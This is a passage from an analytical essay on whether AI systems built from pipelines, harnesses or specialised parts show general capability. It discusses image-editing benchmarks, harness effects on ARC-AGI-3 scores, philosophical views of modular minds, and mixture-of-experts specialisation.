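I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; C)

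where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. In words, the new picture can't reveal more about the room than the caption did, so the rug's real pattern is lost unless the caption describes it. RISEBench, a test of image editing introduced in *Envisioning Beyond the Pixels* (2025), therefore includes a score for how well a system preserves whatever the request didn't mention, which helps to expose systems that redraw the scene from scratch.

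Engineers can avoid this limit by giving the drawing network the photo as well as the instruction. However, passing pictures along can reduce their quality. *MSRAMIE* (2026), which describes a system for requests that contain several edits, notes that repeatedly encoding and decoding an image degrades it.

### What separate models offer in return

Engineers can replace one part of a pipeline without retraining the rest. MSRAMIE, for instance, can use any compatible image editor to do the drawing. Engineers or a model can also inspect the work between stages.

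*From Plans to Pixels* (Sundara Rajan, Singh and Lee, 2026) uses such checks in a pipeline for vague requests, such as adapting an advertisement for a rural audience. A planner divides the request into small edits, and a second model, the orchestrator, chooses a tool and a part of the image for each. The software tries the three or five most promising choices, and a verifier picks the best result before the next edit begins.

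They also trained the orchestrator on a judge's scores for actual edits, so a pipeline can learn from its results even if the editing tools stay fixed. To make this practical, they scored each edit on the original image and ignored earlier edits. That is reasonable for an advertisement's slogan and background, which hardly affect each other. It would work badly for the piano request if the piano had to go in the space that an earlier edit cleared.

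End-to-end training can also adjust the part that draws. *ReasonUni* (2026) describes a unified model that writes K different plans for an edit and draws M pictures from each. If rₖₘ is the score of picture m from plan k, the plan's own score is

Rₖ = (1/M) Σ rₖₘ

Training favours plans whose pictures score well on average, and separately favours the better pictures from each plan. The scores of the final pictures therefore provide feedback on both planning and drawing.

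### A planner and an executor against one model

Wu and colleagues, whose task-split network avoided most of the conflict between interpreting and producing images, used that network for a fairly well-matched comparison of the two designs. They trained three models from the same starting weights on the same examples of edits that require reasoning, arranged in different ways:

- The end-to-end model received a photo and an indirect request, reasoned about it, wrote an explicit editing instruction and produced the picture.
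- The planner received the photo and the request, and produced only the explicit instruction.
- The executor received the photo, the request and the explicit instruction, and produced the picture.

An indirect request might be "show an ice cream after an hour in the sun", and the matching explicit instruction would be "melt the ice cream". In the test, the planner wrote the instructions for the executor.

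On RISEBench, the end-to-end model scored 18.88% and the pipeline 16.66%. The benchmark has 360 problems, and all the reported percentages match whole numbers of problems:

| Type of reasoning | Problems | Solved by the pipeline | Solved by the end-to-end model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change over time | 85 | 16 | 19 |
| Cause and effect | 90 | 20 | 25 |
| Space | 100 | 14 | 16 |
| Logic | 85 | 10 | 8 |
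| Total | 360 | 60 | 68 |

A gap of eight problems is weak evidence. If the two systems were equally good and their successes were independent, chance would produce a gap this large more than 40% of the time. Because both systems were tested on the same problems, comparing their results problem by problem could give a clearer answer. But the gap would be statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold only if their results differed on about a dozen problems or fewer, and two separately trained systems with such low scores probably differed on more. The pipeline won on logical edits by two problems, which is far too few to show that it is better at them.

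The end-to-end model also beat the pipeline on KRIS-Bench, a larger test of edits that require knowledge, by 68.33 to 66.48. It led in all three categories, which makes the result somewhat more convincing. But Wu and colleagues trained only one model for each format and reported no error bars, so another round of training might reverse the result. The pipeline scored lower even though it had two full-sized networks, each able to specialise in half of the job.

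If the end-to-end model really is better, a text-only handover can't be the reason, because the executor had the original photo and the request. But the executor received only the planner's instruction, not its reasoning, while the end-to-end model could use everything it had written. Training on the whole job may also have given the end-to-end model more useful internal features. Giving the executor the planner's full reasoning would help to separate these explanations, but Wu and colleagues report no such test.

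### Splitting a unified model's work into steps

*RealUnify* (Shi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests unified models on the same work done directly and in separate steps. The benchmark has 1,000 problems. In 600 of them, the model has to work something out before it draws. For example, it may get a short computer program and have to draw whatever the output describes, such as three white rabbits. In the other 400, making a picture should help the model answer a question, such as how many birds are in an image that has been cut into shuffled patches.

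In the stepwise version of the drawing problems, the model first rewrote the request in plain terms and then drew from the rewritten version. In the stepwise version of the questions, it first edited the image, for instance by putting the patches back in order, and then answered. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

| System | Drawing, direct | Drawing, in steps | Questions, direct | Questions, in steps |
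|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 32.7 | 47.7 | 39.3 | 35.8 |
| Ovis-U1 | 31.2 | 39.3 | 39.0 | 29.5 |
| OneCAT | 37.5 | 39.0 | 31.3 | 29.3 |
| OmniGen2 | 30.3 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 30.8 |
| GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.2 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 31.8 |

The last row combines the strongest specialists that Shi and colleagues tested. Its direct scores come from GPT-Image-1 alone for drawing and Gemini 2.5 Pro alone for questions. When the work was done in steps, all 11 open unified models did better at drawing, though some gained almost nothing, and all eight that could edit images did worse on the questions.

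Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the pictures, but human graders found a similar improvement for BAGEL, from 31.5 to 44.2. The benchmark contains mistakes. In one example in the supplement to *RealUnify*, the program prints "3 dogs." but the supposedly correct picture shows three cats. Such mistakes affect both direct and stepwise answers, so they distort the comparison less than the scores.

BAGEL drew better when it wrote down the result first. On the problems with computer programs, its score rose from 7% to 40%. The same network did both steps, so this improvement isn't evidence for using separate models. BAGEL could evidently work out many answers that it failed to use when it drew directly. The written result became part of the input for the drawing, much as writing "Tanzania" helps a language model to name the country's capital. *InternVL-U* (2026) reports that a unified model followed RISEBench's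 instructions significantly better when it reasoned explicitly before editing. Developers can train a unified model to take this step by itself, as Wu and colleagues did.

On the questions, the extra editing step often destroyed information. The models seem to have answered from the edited image alone, since the prompt for that step has room for only one image, so they lost any detail the edit had damaged. The results by question type fit this explanation. Six of the eight models did better on shuffled images after trying to restore them, although most of the gains were small. When the image was intact and the edit only had to highlight a detail, Ovis-U1's score fell from 60% to 31%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73% on these questions by itself and 21% with GPT-Image-1's edited pictures. Using the edited pictures raised its score from 43% to 50% on mazes and maps, where the edit marked a route.

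An intermediate step therefore tends to help when it supplies something the next step would otherwise lack, and to hurt when it replaces a good input with a worse one. This matters more than whether the system uses one network or two.

The specialists scored 72.7 on drawing, well above the 63.0 for Google's Nano Banana, the best unified model in the test. That is good evidence that a pipeline of strong parts could beat the unified models of 2025. It doesn't show that the pipeline design caused the higher score, because Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been better at reasoning. Shi and colleagues didn't test Nano Banana in steps.

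### Newer pipelines

Engineers can avoid much of the damage from a bad intermediate image by keeping the original. *ETCHR* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a separate editor changes the image to suit the question. The answering model then checks the result, and the system uses the original image if the edit looks unreliable. On a mixture of questions about fine detail, charts, mazes, jigsaws and three-dimensional scenes, the pipeline raised the average score of Qwen3-VL-8B from 55.95 to 60.77 and that of the stronger Kimi K2.5 from 76.55 to 81.16. In contrast, every unified model that Shi and colleagues tested did worse when it edited the image before answering. The fallback probably explains part of the difference, and the better editor may also contribute.

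In *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline around a much weaker model, the open image editor FLUX.2 Klein 9B, which on its own solved 12.9% of the 1,000 problems in their extended version of RISEBench. Their system, RISE-Agent, combines it with GPT-5.1 as the planner and Gemini-3-Flash as the verifier. The planner can call programs that solve sudokus or find shortest paths, and the system can draw lines or change labels exactly, without changing any other pixel. With no further training, the system solved 48.0% of the problems. The best result from a model working alone was 56.6%, for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, although OpenAI may be using more than one network behind that name.

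This is strong evidence that a good planner, a checker and exact tools can make up for most of an editor's weakness in reasoning. But the designs weren't compared on equal terms, because GPT-5.1 reasons far better than the editor. The score may also be somewhat too high. Gemini-3-Flash both checked RISE-Agent's drafts and graded two of the three qualities that counted towards success, so the system could revise a picture until it passed a check by the same model that would later grade it.

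On logical edits with English instructions, RISE-Agent solved 39.0% of the problems and Sunburst 27.0%. An advantage for RISE-Agent would make sense, because a program can solve a sudoku without mistakes and write each digit in the right square. But when Yang and colleagues gave the same problems with Chinese instructions, RISE-Agent solved 25.0% and Sunburst 29.0%. Exact tools work equally well in any language, so either the planner used them less effectively in Chinese or the lead in English was partly chance. On chains of three to five edits, where one error can spoil everything after it, Sunburst was ahead in both languages.

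### When each design wins

A pipeline will probably do better when its specialists are much stronger than any available unified model, or when an ordinary program can do part of the job exactly. One network should do better when the plan and the picture depend on each other in ways that are hard to put into an instruction. For the piano request, "put the piano where the bookcase was" is easy to write, but the instruction would also have to cover how the piano should fit under a sloping ceiling or catch the light from the window. The case for the single network is much weaker, because the matched comparisons supporting it are mainly those of Wu and colleagues, who used small models and found narrow leads.

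Wu and colleagues' end-to-end model is a counterexample to the assembly claim, even if their comparison was a draw. On 68 problems, a single network interpreted the photo, worked out the edit and drew it correctly. The model's low score shows that it is unreliable, but the claim is about whether one network can combine these steps at all.

The claim fits RISE-Agent much better, because its editor alone solves only about a quarter as many problems as the whole system. But a neural network still does the planning in RISE-Agent, as in HuggingGPT.

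## Do the tools and software around a model count as part of its ability?

A harness can greatly change a model's score without changing its weights. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with one harness and 99.9% on the same games with another. Astra's result on this test of general intelligence was nearly perfect if the better harness counts as part of its ability, and well short of that if it doesn't. The assembly claim depends on the same question, because it attributes a combined system's work to the assembly rather than the network.

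### Testing abilities without tools

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes the stricter view. It defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. It measures this with ten abilities, based on a psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep information from recent experience. One test question is about a film the user showed the model the previous weekend.

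A developer can work around this weakness by putting old conversations into the prompt or letting the model search a file of them. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because each uses a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. They therefore test some abilities, including long-term memory, without outside tools. They argue that very long prompts are expensive and won't work for tasks that take days or weeks, and that looking things up isn't the same as learning from experience.

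Testing a model without its tools is a sensible way to find weaknesses, just as a teacher takes away the calculator to find out whether a child can multiply. Such weaknesses also matter in practice, since the agents in OSWorld 2.0 often lost track of long jobs even though they could operate the programs.

Scoring a model without its tools is a worse way to find out what the whole system can do. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI with a total score of 90% and no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia. A good external record might remove much of the practical harm, though. They also suggest that a separate module could supply the missing memory by continually adjusting the model's weights, so they don't object to added parts as such. Their scores are also old, since in August 2026 the paper's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

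### Judging a system by what it does

The opposite view is that only results matter. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed a scale of "levels of AGI" based on how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "competent" AGI on this scale would match the median skilled adult on most tasks, and a "superhuman" one would outperform everyone. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) explains that Morris and colleagues define AGI by capabilities instead of processes because researchers know little about how many AI systems work inside, though they allow that this could change. On their view, a system that reliably recalls last week's conversation can remember, whether the record is in its weights or in a file.

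*Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists knowing when to ask a person for clarification among its requirements for generality. By that standard, a system that asks when it needs to is more capable, even though part of its answer comes from someone else.

It is also unclear what counts as a tool in tool-free testing. Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which lets it reason in writing before it answers some questions. That looks very much like a contortion, since the written steps make up for the limits of a single forward pass. With no harness at all, an LLM would produce only one set of next-token probabilities.

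Developers can also build features of the surrounding software into the model itself. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the puzzle games that Astra played, points out that outside researchers first added written reasoning to GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built it into o1. The foundation expects other good ideas from harnesses to be built into models too. For a closed model, outsiders often can't tell which abilities come from the weights and which from software behind the developer's interface.

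Judging ability only by results is misleading if anything can count as part of the system. Suppose an engineer studies each new task, rewrites the software around the model, and runs the model again. Together they might handle almost any task, but most of that generality would come from the engineer.

### Otto's notebook

Philosophers were arguing about a similar case long before LLMs. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers compared two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he takes everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does the same job for Otto that memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook.

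They didn't extend this to every useful object. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. He wrote the address there because he had accepted it as true. A library book he has never opened meets almost none of these conditions.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected that a close connection to a thinking process doesn't make something part of that process. Philosophers still disagree about this, but we can decide who deserves credit without settling it. Otto found out the address and wrote it down, so nobody else deserves credit for his knowing it, even if the notebook isn't part of his mind. If a carer had planned the whole trip and written down every turn, Otto would still reach the museum, but the carer would deserve the credit for the planning.

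### What the builder contributed

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, after allowing for what it already knew and how much it has practised. Without that allowance, a developer could make a system look intelligent by supplying unlimited knowledge or practice. He therefore asks whether a system can handle situations that neither it nor its developer has met before. If the developer anticipated a problem and wrote the answer into the program, solving it shows little of this ability, even if the program has never met the problem before.

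Applied to harnesses, this means asking what the software gives the model:

- **Memory.** The harness returns information that the model itself observed or worked out. The credit stays with the model.
- **A missing skill.** The harness does something that the model can't do, as the image editor does in the piano request. The credit for that part goes to the tool's builder.
- **The solution.** The harness contains what a person worked out about the task. If a furniture shop's engineers had already decided where a piano should go in that room, the model would deserve little credit for the layout.

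The ARC Prize Foundation built a harness that replays moves recorded from human players, and it scores 100% on all the public ARC-AGI-3 games. This is an extreme example of a harness that supplies the solution. The recording is also a kind of memory, but it doesn't count as the model's ability, however the harness stores it, because people worked out the moves.

Less extreme harnesses can supply part of a solution. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the whole public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without such a harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. These are only two games, but they illustrate a useful test of whether a harness supplies general help, which is whether it also works on problems its builders didn't have in mind.

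### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

Each ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. For each completed level, the score is roughly

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions that the human comparison player needed and a is the number the model needed. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more, and there is a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games, which are harder than the 25 public ones.

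It now tests them with two harnesses of its own. The Standard harness keeps a text record of the game and the model's visible replies, and drops the oldest turns when the record gets too long. It discards the model's hidden reasoning after each turn, but the prompt tells the model that its entire reply will carry over to the next turn, so it can include notes to itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. It keeps the hidden reasoning between turns and replaces old turns with a summary, which is called compaction.

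Suppose that on turn 12 a model works out that clicking a tile also changes the tile's neighbours, but its visible reply contains only the next click. With the Standard harness, it has to work out the rule again on turn 13 from the record. Once the relevant turns drop out of the record, it may have to repeat the experiment, which uses more actions and lowers its score. With the Provider Adapter, it can continue from its earlier reasoning.

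ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is large at every setting. Getting the better score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

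In the last row, Astra doesn't reason in private, so the Provider Adapter should have little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet it still raises the score by more than 60 points. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from summarising old turns instead of dropping them. Astra also did better with the Standard harness at no effort than at low effort, possibly because without private reasoning it does more of its thinking in the visible replies, which that harness keeps.

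OpenAI had already described the effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI's Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, while producing a sixth as many output tokens. They explain that OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and uses both features in its own products, so the official harness tested Sol in conditions that differed from its training and normal use. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, but ARC Prize later found the same kind of gap in its own tests of Astra.

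ARC Prize publishes both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, so companies can be compared fairly, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Reporting both is the right policy, but it only helps if people compare scores from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's Standard score of 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol's.

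### Memory or solution?

The Provider Adapter mainly supplies memory, so the credit for the 99.9% belongs to Astra. The harness contains no rules or strategies for the semi-private games. It gives Astra access to its own earlier observations and conclusions, using features any developer can switch on for other tasks.

The human testers had no notepads or code, but they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. A person who lost all private reasoning after each move and had only brief notes would probably also need many more actions. If the aim is to compare Astra's learning with a person's, the Provider Adapter is arguably the fairer condition.

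Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tested which parts of the harness matter by changing them one at a time. He used another model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four public games. It averaged 9.2% with a close copy of the Standard harness and 71.8% with the Provider Adapter. When he changed the Standard harness to have the model summarise old turns instead of dropping them, the average rose to 63.1%, which closed 86% of the gap. When he then removed the invitation to take notes, the average fell to 36.3%.

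These figures are shaky because Lencevicius counted only one run for each harness and game, and two runs of the same game with the same harness scored 58% and 18%. He also chose games on which the published gap was already large. His second experiment gives firmer evidence that losing information can cause failure. A small OpenAI model had to use a fact from earlier in a session after the harness had dropped the turn that contained it. The model succeeded in all 200 sessions where it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of 200 where it couldn't. When the harness kept the full history, the model succeeded every time, whether or not it could look the fact up.

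TNW's headline overstates the harness's contribution. Retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score only to 38.3%, even on an easier set of games, so those features alone can't explain Astra's score. A model also has to be able to use its harness. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), a Qwen model solved 18 of 100 new puzzles with a harness it hadn't been trained to use, and 31 in a simple loop that kept no memory.

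Still, Astra's lower score reveals a real weakness. The Standard harness lets it write down whatever it will need later, and it evidently doesn't always do this well enough. ARC Prize also can't inspect the preserved reasoning, so it has to infer from the harness's design that the reasoning contains only Astra's own work. Hendrycks and colleagues test long-term memory, which has to last from one day to the next. That is much harder than remembering the earlier turns of one game, so the 99.9% doesn't show that Astra would pass their tests.

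### Harness scores from vendors

Companies that sell or promote harnesses have reported near-perfect scores of their own. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents, which makes a software kit for building AI agents, compares its result for Claude Opus 5 with the model's official 30.16%. The official score comes from the semi-private games. The post doesn't say which set it used, but it mentions 25 games, the size of the public set. If Strands Agents used the public set, the two scores come from different games as well as different harnesses.

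Besides memory, its harness gave Opus 5 the ability to search files and run code, and the model wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count tool calls as actions, so a model can write a program that searches thousands of possible moves, and only the moves it finally makes are counted. The model deserves credit for writing the program, but the computer supplies fast, exact searching that the human testers didn't have. Strands Agents describes its harness as the same minimal one that developers use every day, yet the published code is partly based on PRO-LONG, a research system built around these games. ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, and treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

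A perfect score on the public games is weak evidence of generality because anyone can study the games while designing a harness. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) note in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* that several systems designed with human guidance already score 100 on these games with Sol or Opus 5. They argue that if an engineer has to redesign the software for every new task, the improvement is in the engineer's understanding.

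Lehmann and Vahdati therefore had models build their own harnesses. Each model worked in a fixed, general-purpose coding program and revised its harness twice using results from five public games, with no human edits. They then tested every version on twenty other public games. The 27 series of harnesses ranged from complete failure to nearly perfect scores. The first versions averaged about 24.5, and two rounds of revision added only 2.8 points, a gain that could easily be chance. A model that builds a successful harness this way deserves much of the credit that would otherwise go to an engineer, but so far models can't reliably improve the harnesses they build.

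## Does being built from specialised parts count against general capability?

Even a system that no engineer alters after its release faces an objection if its designers assembled it from specialised parts:

1. General capability requires one mechanism that works across tasks.
2. A modular system contains only narrow mechanisms, joined by connections that its designers chose.
3. Its breadth is therefore only a list of skills, and it will fail at any task that isn't on the list.

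Świechowski came close to making this argument when he wrote that human intelligence is not a portfolio of specialised algorithms. The argument fits a fixed pipeline well. A system in which a captioning network feeds a drawing network can redraw a room from a photo, but it can't check the drawing against the photo, because no part of it can use the captioning network for anything else.

The premise about connections fails when a system chooses its own connections. VisProg, which planned image edits by writing short programs, had 20 modules, so it could call them in 20⁵ = 3.2 million sequences of five. Its designers can't have planned each sequence. Nearly all of them are useless, so whatever picks a useful one has to handle a wide range of requests. VisProg picked its sequences with GPT-3, which is not a narrow mechanism.

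The premise about one mechanism could mean that the system as a whole must work across tasks, which is true by definition but doesn't exclude modular systems. It could also mean that some single component must have the broad ability. That needs a separate argument, since a whole can do things that none of its parts can, just as a person can speak French although none of their neurons can.

The opposite argument is that human minds are general even though they seem to have specialised parts, such as those for recognising faces. Specialised parts therefore can't rule out generality, which may lie in how a mind selects and combines them. This is a good reply to the claim that a modular system could never be general, but it doesn't show that any particular AI system is general. It also relies on psychology that is still in dispute.

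### Fodor's central systems

Jerry Fodor, who later criticised neural networks with Pylyshyn, gave the classic account of mental modules in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features he attributed to them, including speed, automatic operation, a narrow subject matter and a tendency to break down separately. The most important is informational encapsulation, which means that a module can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. Vision apparently can't use what that person knows. The drawing network in a simple pipeline is encapsulated in much the same way, since it has no access to anything the caption leaves out.

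Fodor thought that perception and language were modular, but that the central systems people use to decide what to believe were not. Anything a person knows might be relevant to a belief, as when a fact about plants settles a question in astronomy. People also judge a belief by how well it fits with everything else they think, for example by whether it makes their beliefs simpler overall. An encapsulated system couldn't draw on such distant facts or judge that fit, because it wouldn't have access to the rest of what the person knows.

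Fodor's account gives some support to both sides. He holds that a general mind can contain specialised parts, but only if something unspecialised uses what they produce. A set of encapsulated modules alone would not be general.

Some critics of Fodor's account doubt that even perception is encapsulated. People who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes, so hearing can affect what they see. A brain region once thought to be reserved for faces also responds to cars and birds. Other critics think more of the mind is modular than Fodor allowed. Peter Carruthers argued in 2006 that reasoning is modular too, but his modules can draw on some outside information. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this doesn't refute Fodor's argument, which was about modules that can't draw on outside information.

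Carruthers argued that the mind is built from specialised parts, partly because a mind with access to everything it knows would take too long to think. Samuels replied that a system can have access to a whole database without searching all of it. He also doubted that a large collection of specialised problem-solvers would do better than a few general ones with a library of specialised programs. An LLM with tools looks very much like the latter.

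### Minsky's society and Drexler's services

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, went much further than Fodor in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He proposed that a mind consists of many simple agents, none of which is intelligent. In his best-known example, an agent called Builder only switches on other agents, which begin a tower of blocks, add blocks and decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks relies on others to find a block, get it and put it in place. Together, these agents can build towers. Minsky thought that intelligence came from the variety of such agents rather than from any single principle.

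Minsky's example answers the demand for one general mechanism, but a society of agents wired in advance to build towers would be the list of skills that the critics describe. He therefore needed to explain how agents start working together on something new. He suggested that the mind records which agents were active when it solved a problem, so that it can switch them on again later. This explains how a mind repeats a successful combination better than it explains how a mind finds a new one. The book is also more a collection of suggestions than a theory that anyone could test as a whole.

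In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) applied a similar idea to AI. He described "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), a growing set of systems that each do a fairly narrow job and together can do almost anything. In a 2018 talk published by Effective Altruism, he said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI". He compared the services to a company, in which chemists, accountants and engineers learn and work separately because their subjects have little to do with each other. He pictured possible tasks as a space and services as tiles that cover parts of it. Software could represent tasks and services as long lists of numbers and pick the service closest to the task. If a task fell into a gap between tiles, a service that develops new services would fill it.

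A service that develops other services answers the objection that a modular system can do only what its existing parts can do. But that service then has the hard job of understanding a task that no existing part can do and working out what could do it. Drexler expected it to delegate to narrower services, but something still has to decide what to delegate. Until machines can do this reliably, the system's generality depends partly on the people who develop AI.

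Drexler's comparison with a company also works best when the jobs are nearly independent. An accountant seldom needs to know how a chemical reaction works, whereas the best place for a piano depends on details of the room that are hard to describe in an instruction. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blog post based on several conversations with Drexler, called his ideas important but was sceptical of many of his conclusions.

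Later events support about half of his view. He wrote that it was hard to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. A single LLM can now cover far more of that range than he expected. But developers now routinely give LLMs specialised tools, which fits his claim that broad systems coordinate narrower ones.

### Four things called "modular"

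Drexler also made a claim about single networks. If a job naturally divides into different parts, he argued, training one network to do all of it will reproduce those divisions inside the network, where they are harder to observe. A system can therefore be modular even if nobody assembled it from parts. People use the word for at least four arrangements:

| Arrangement | The parts | What passes between them | How a part gets its work |
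|---|---|---|---|
| Separate programs | Networks or ordinary software, built separately | Text, images or files | A designer's script or a controller |
| Branches trained together | Sets of weights in one network | Internal representations | A fixed rule, such as the type of token |
| Mixture-of-experts layers | Small networks within a layer | Internal representations | A router that learns in training |
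| Specialisation in an ordinary network | Groups of neurons, or patterns across them | Internal representations | Every part runs, but each matters more for some inputs |

The argument against modular systems is mostly about separate programs. The task-split network that both interpreted and drew images had separate branches, but they were trained together and could use each other's information through attention. Its designers chose where to divide the weights, and training determined what the branches exchanged.

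### What experts specialise in

The name "mixture of experts" suggests a committee with a mathematician, a programmer and a translator, but the experts in these models seldom divide the work like that. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large block of a network with several smaller ones, the experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores every expert, and only the k experts with the highest scores process the token. The layer's output is

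y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

where x is the token's internal representation, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it, and the sum runs over the chosen experts. In one common version, if k is 2 and the top two scores are 2 and 1, the weights are e²/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 and 0.27.

The main purpose of mixture-of-experts layers is to save computation, because a model can have a huge number of weights and use only a small fraction of them for each token. The router chooses experts separately for every token in every such layer, so the tokens in a translation request pass through many different experts rather than all going to one translation expert.

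A 2024 study of Mixtral, a model of this type from the French company Mistral, found that its experts received much the same mixture of subjects and that routing followed grammar more than topic. *RouterInterp* (2026) repeats the analysis on a newer model. For each expert Eᵢ and each type of text u, it calculates

p(u | Eᵢ) / p(u)

which compares the share of the expert's tokens that come from that type of text with the type's share of all the text. If computer code made up 10% of the text but 30% of an expert's tokens, the ratio would be 3. Task specialists would have ratios near zero for most types and very high ratios for a few. Most of the measured ratios were instead at or a little below 1. The categories were collections of documents by source, so an expert could still specialise in a subject that cuts across them.

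Experts usually specialise in something much narrower than a task. According to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), experts in the later layers of the OLMoE model do precise jobs, such as closing brackets in mathematical formatting, whatever the document is about. This helps to explain why papers seem to disagree about specialisation. *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026), a survey, notes that OLMoE's developers reported strong specialisation, while *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes "standing committees", groups of experts that do much of the processing in every subject.

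Models that take in images may be a partial exception. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) reports that three such models have experts that are used more for particular subjects. But the top-ranked expert's average share of the weight never exceeded half. How evenly the router spread the weight also depended more on whether a token was text or image than on whether the subject was medicine or mathematics.

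Engineers can create task specialists on purpose. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), ordinary training produced no clear match between tasks and experts. When the researchers added a loss that rewarded such a match, each task went mainly to one expert, and the network's accuracy on the tasks it had trained on stayed about the same. The comparison doesn't show which version would do better on an unfamiliar task.

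### Specialisation inside ordinary networks

Caruana's networks of the 1990s used partly different units for unrelated tasks. Researchers now look for such divisions in much larger networks by disabling some neurons and measuring which abilities get worse, much as neurologists study the effects of brain injuries.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six language models on 46 tasks. For each task, the researchers found the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most and replaced their activity with activity from a different input. This impaired other tasks in the same domain about ten times as much as tasks in other domains, where the average loss was 2.5%. The pattern was similar in all six models. Nobody had assigned neurons to particular tasks, so the result supports Drexler's claim that a network trained on everything will divide up the work internally.

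Studying neurons one at a time can also miss a network's specialised parts. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) searched small networks trained on several tasks for patterns of activity spread over many neurons. Removing different patterns mainly harmed different functions, even though the patterns could share neurons.

Some abilities rely on the same parts of a model. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) tested 20 language models on theory of mind (working out what other people believe or intend) and pragmatics (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words). Disabling the parts of a model most involved in theory of mind also made it worse at pragmatics, and did not clearly harm its basic grammar. The difference between the effects on pragmatics and grammar was not reliable, so the evidence that the damage was specific to pragmatics is mild.

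These experiments test whether abilities can break down separately, which is only one of Fodor's nine features of modules. They don't test encapsulation, which limits a part's access to information elsewhere in the system. Two parts of a network could be damaged separately and still use each other's information all the time, so this kind of specialisation is weak evidence about whether the network can combine information from its parts.

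### A common workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) reports how information moves between such parts. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processors work separately, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it.

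To look for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, they calculated

J = average of ∂h′/∂h

where h is the model's internal activity at one layer and one token, and h′ is its activity in the final layer at that token or a later one. The average covers a thousand varied prompts. It shows which patterns of activity generally make the model more likely to produce a given word, either immediately or later on. They could then read off the words that a model was disposed to use even when it never wrote them.

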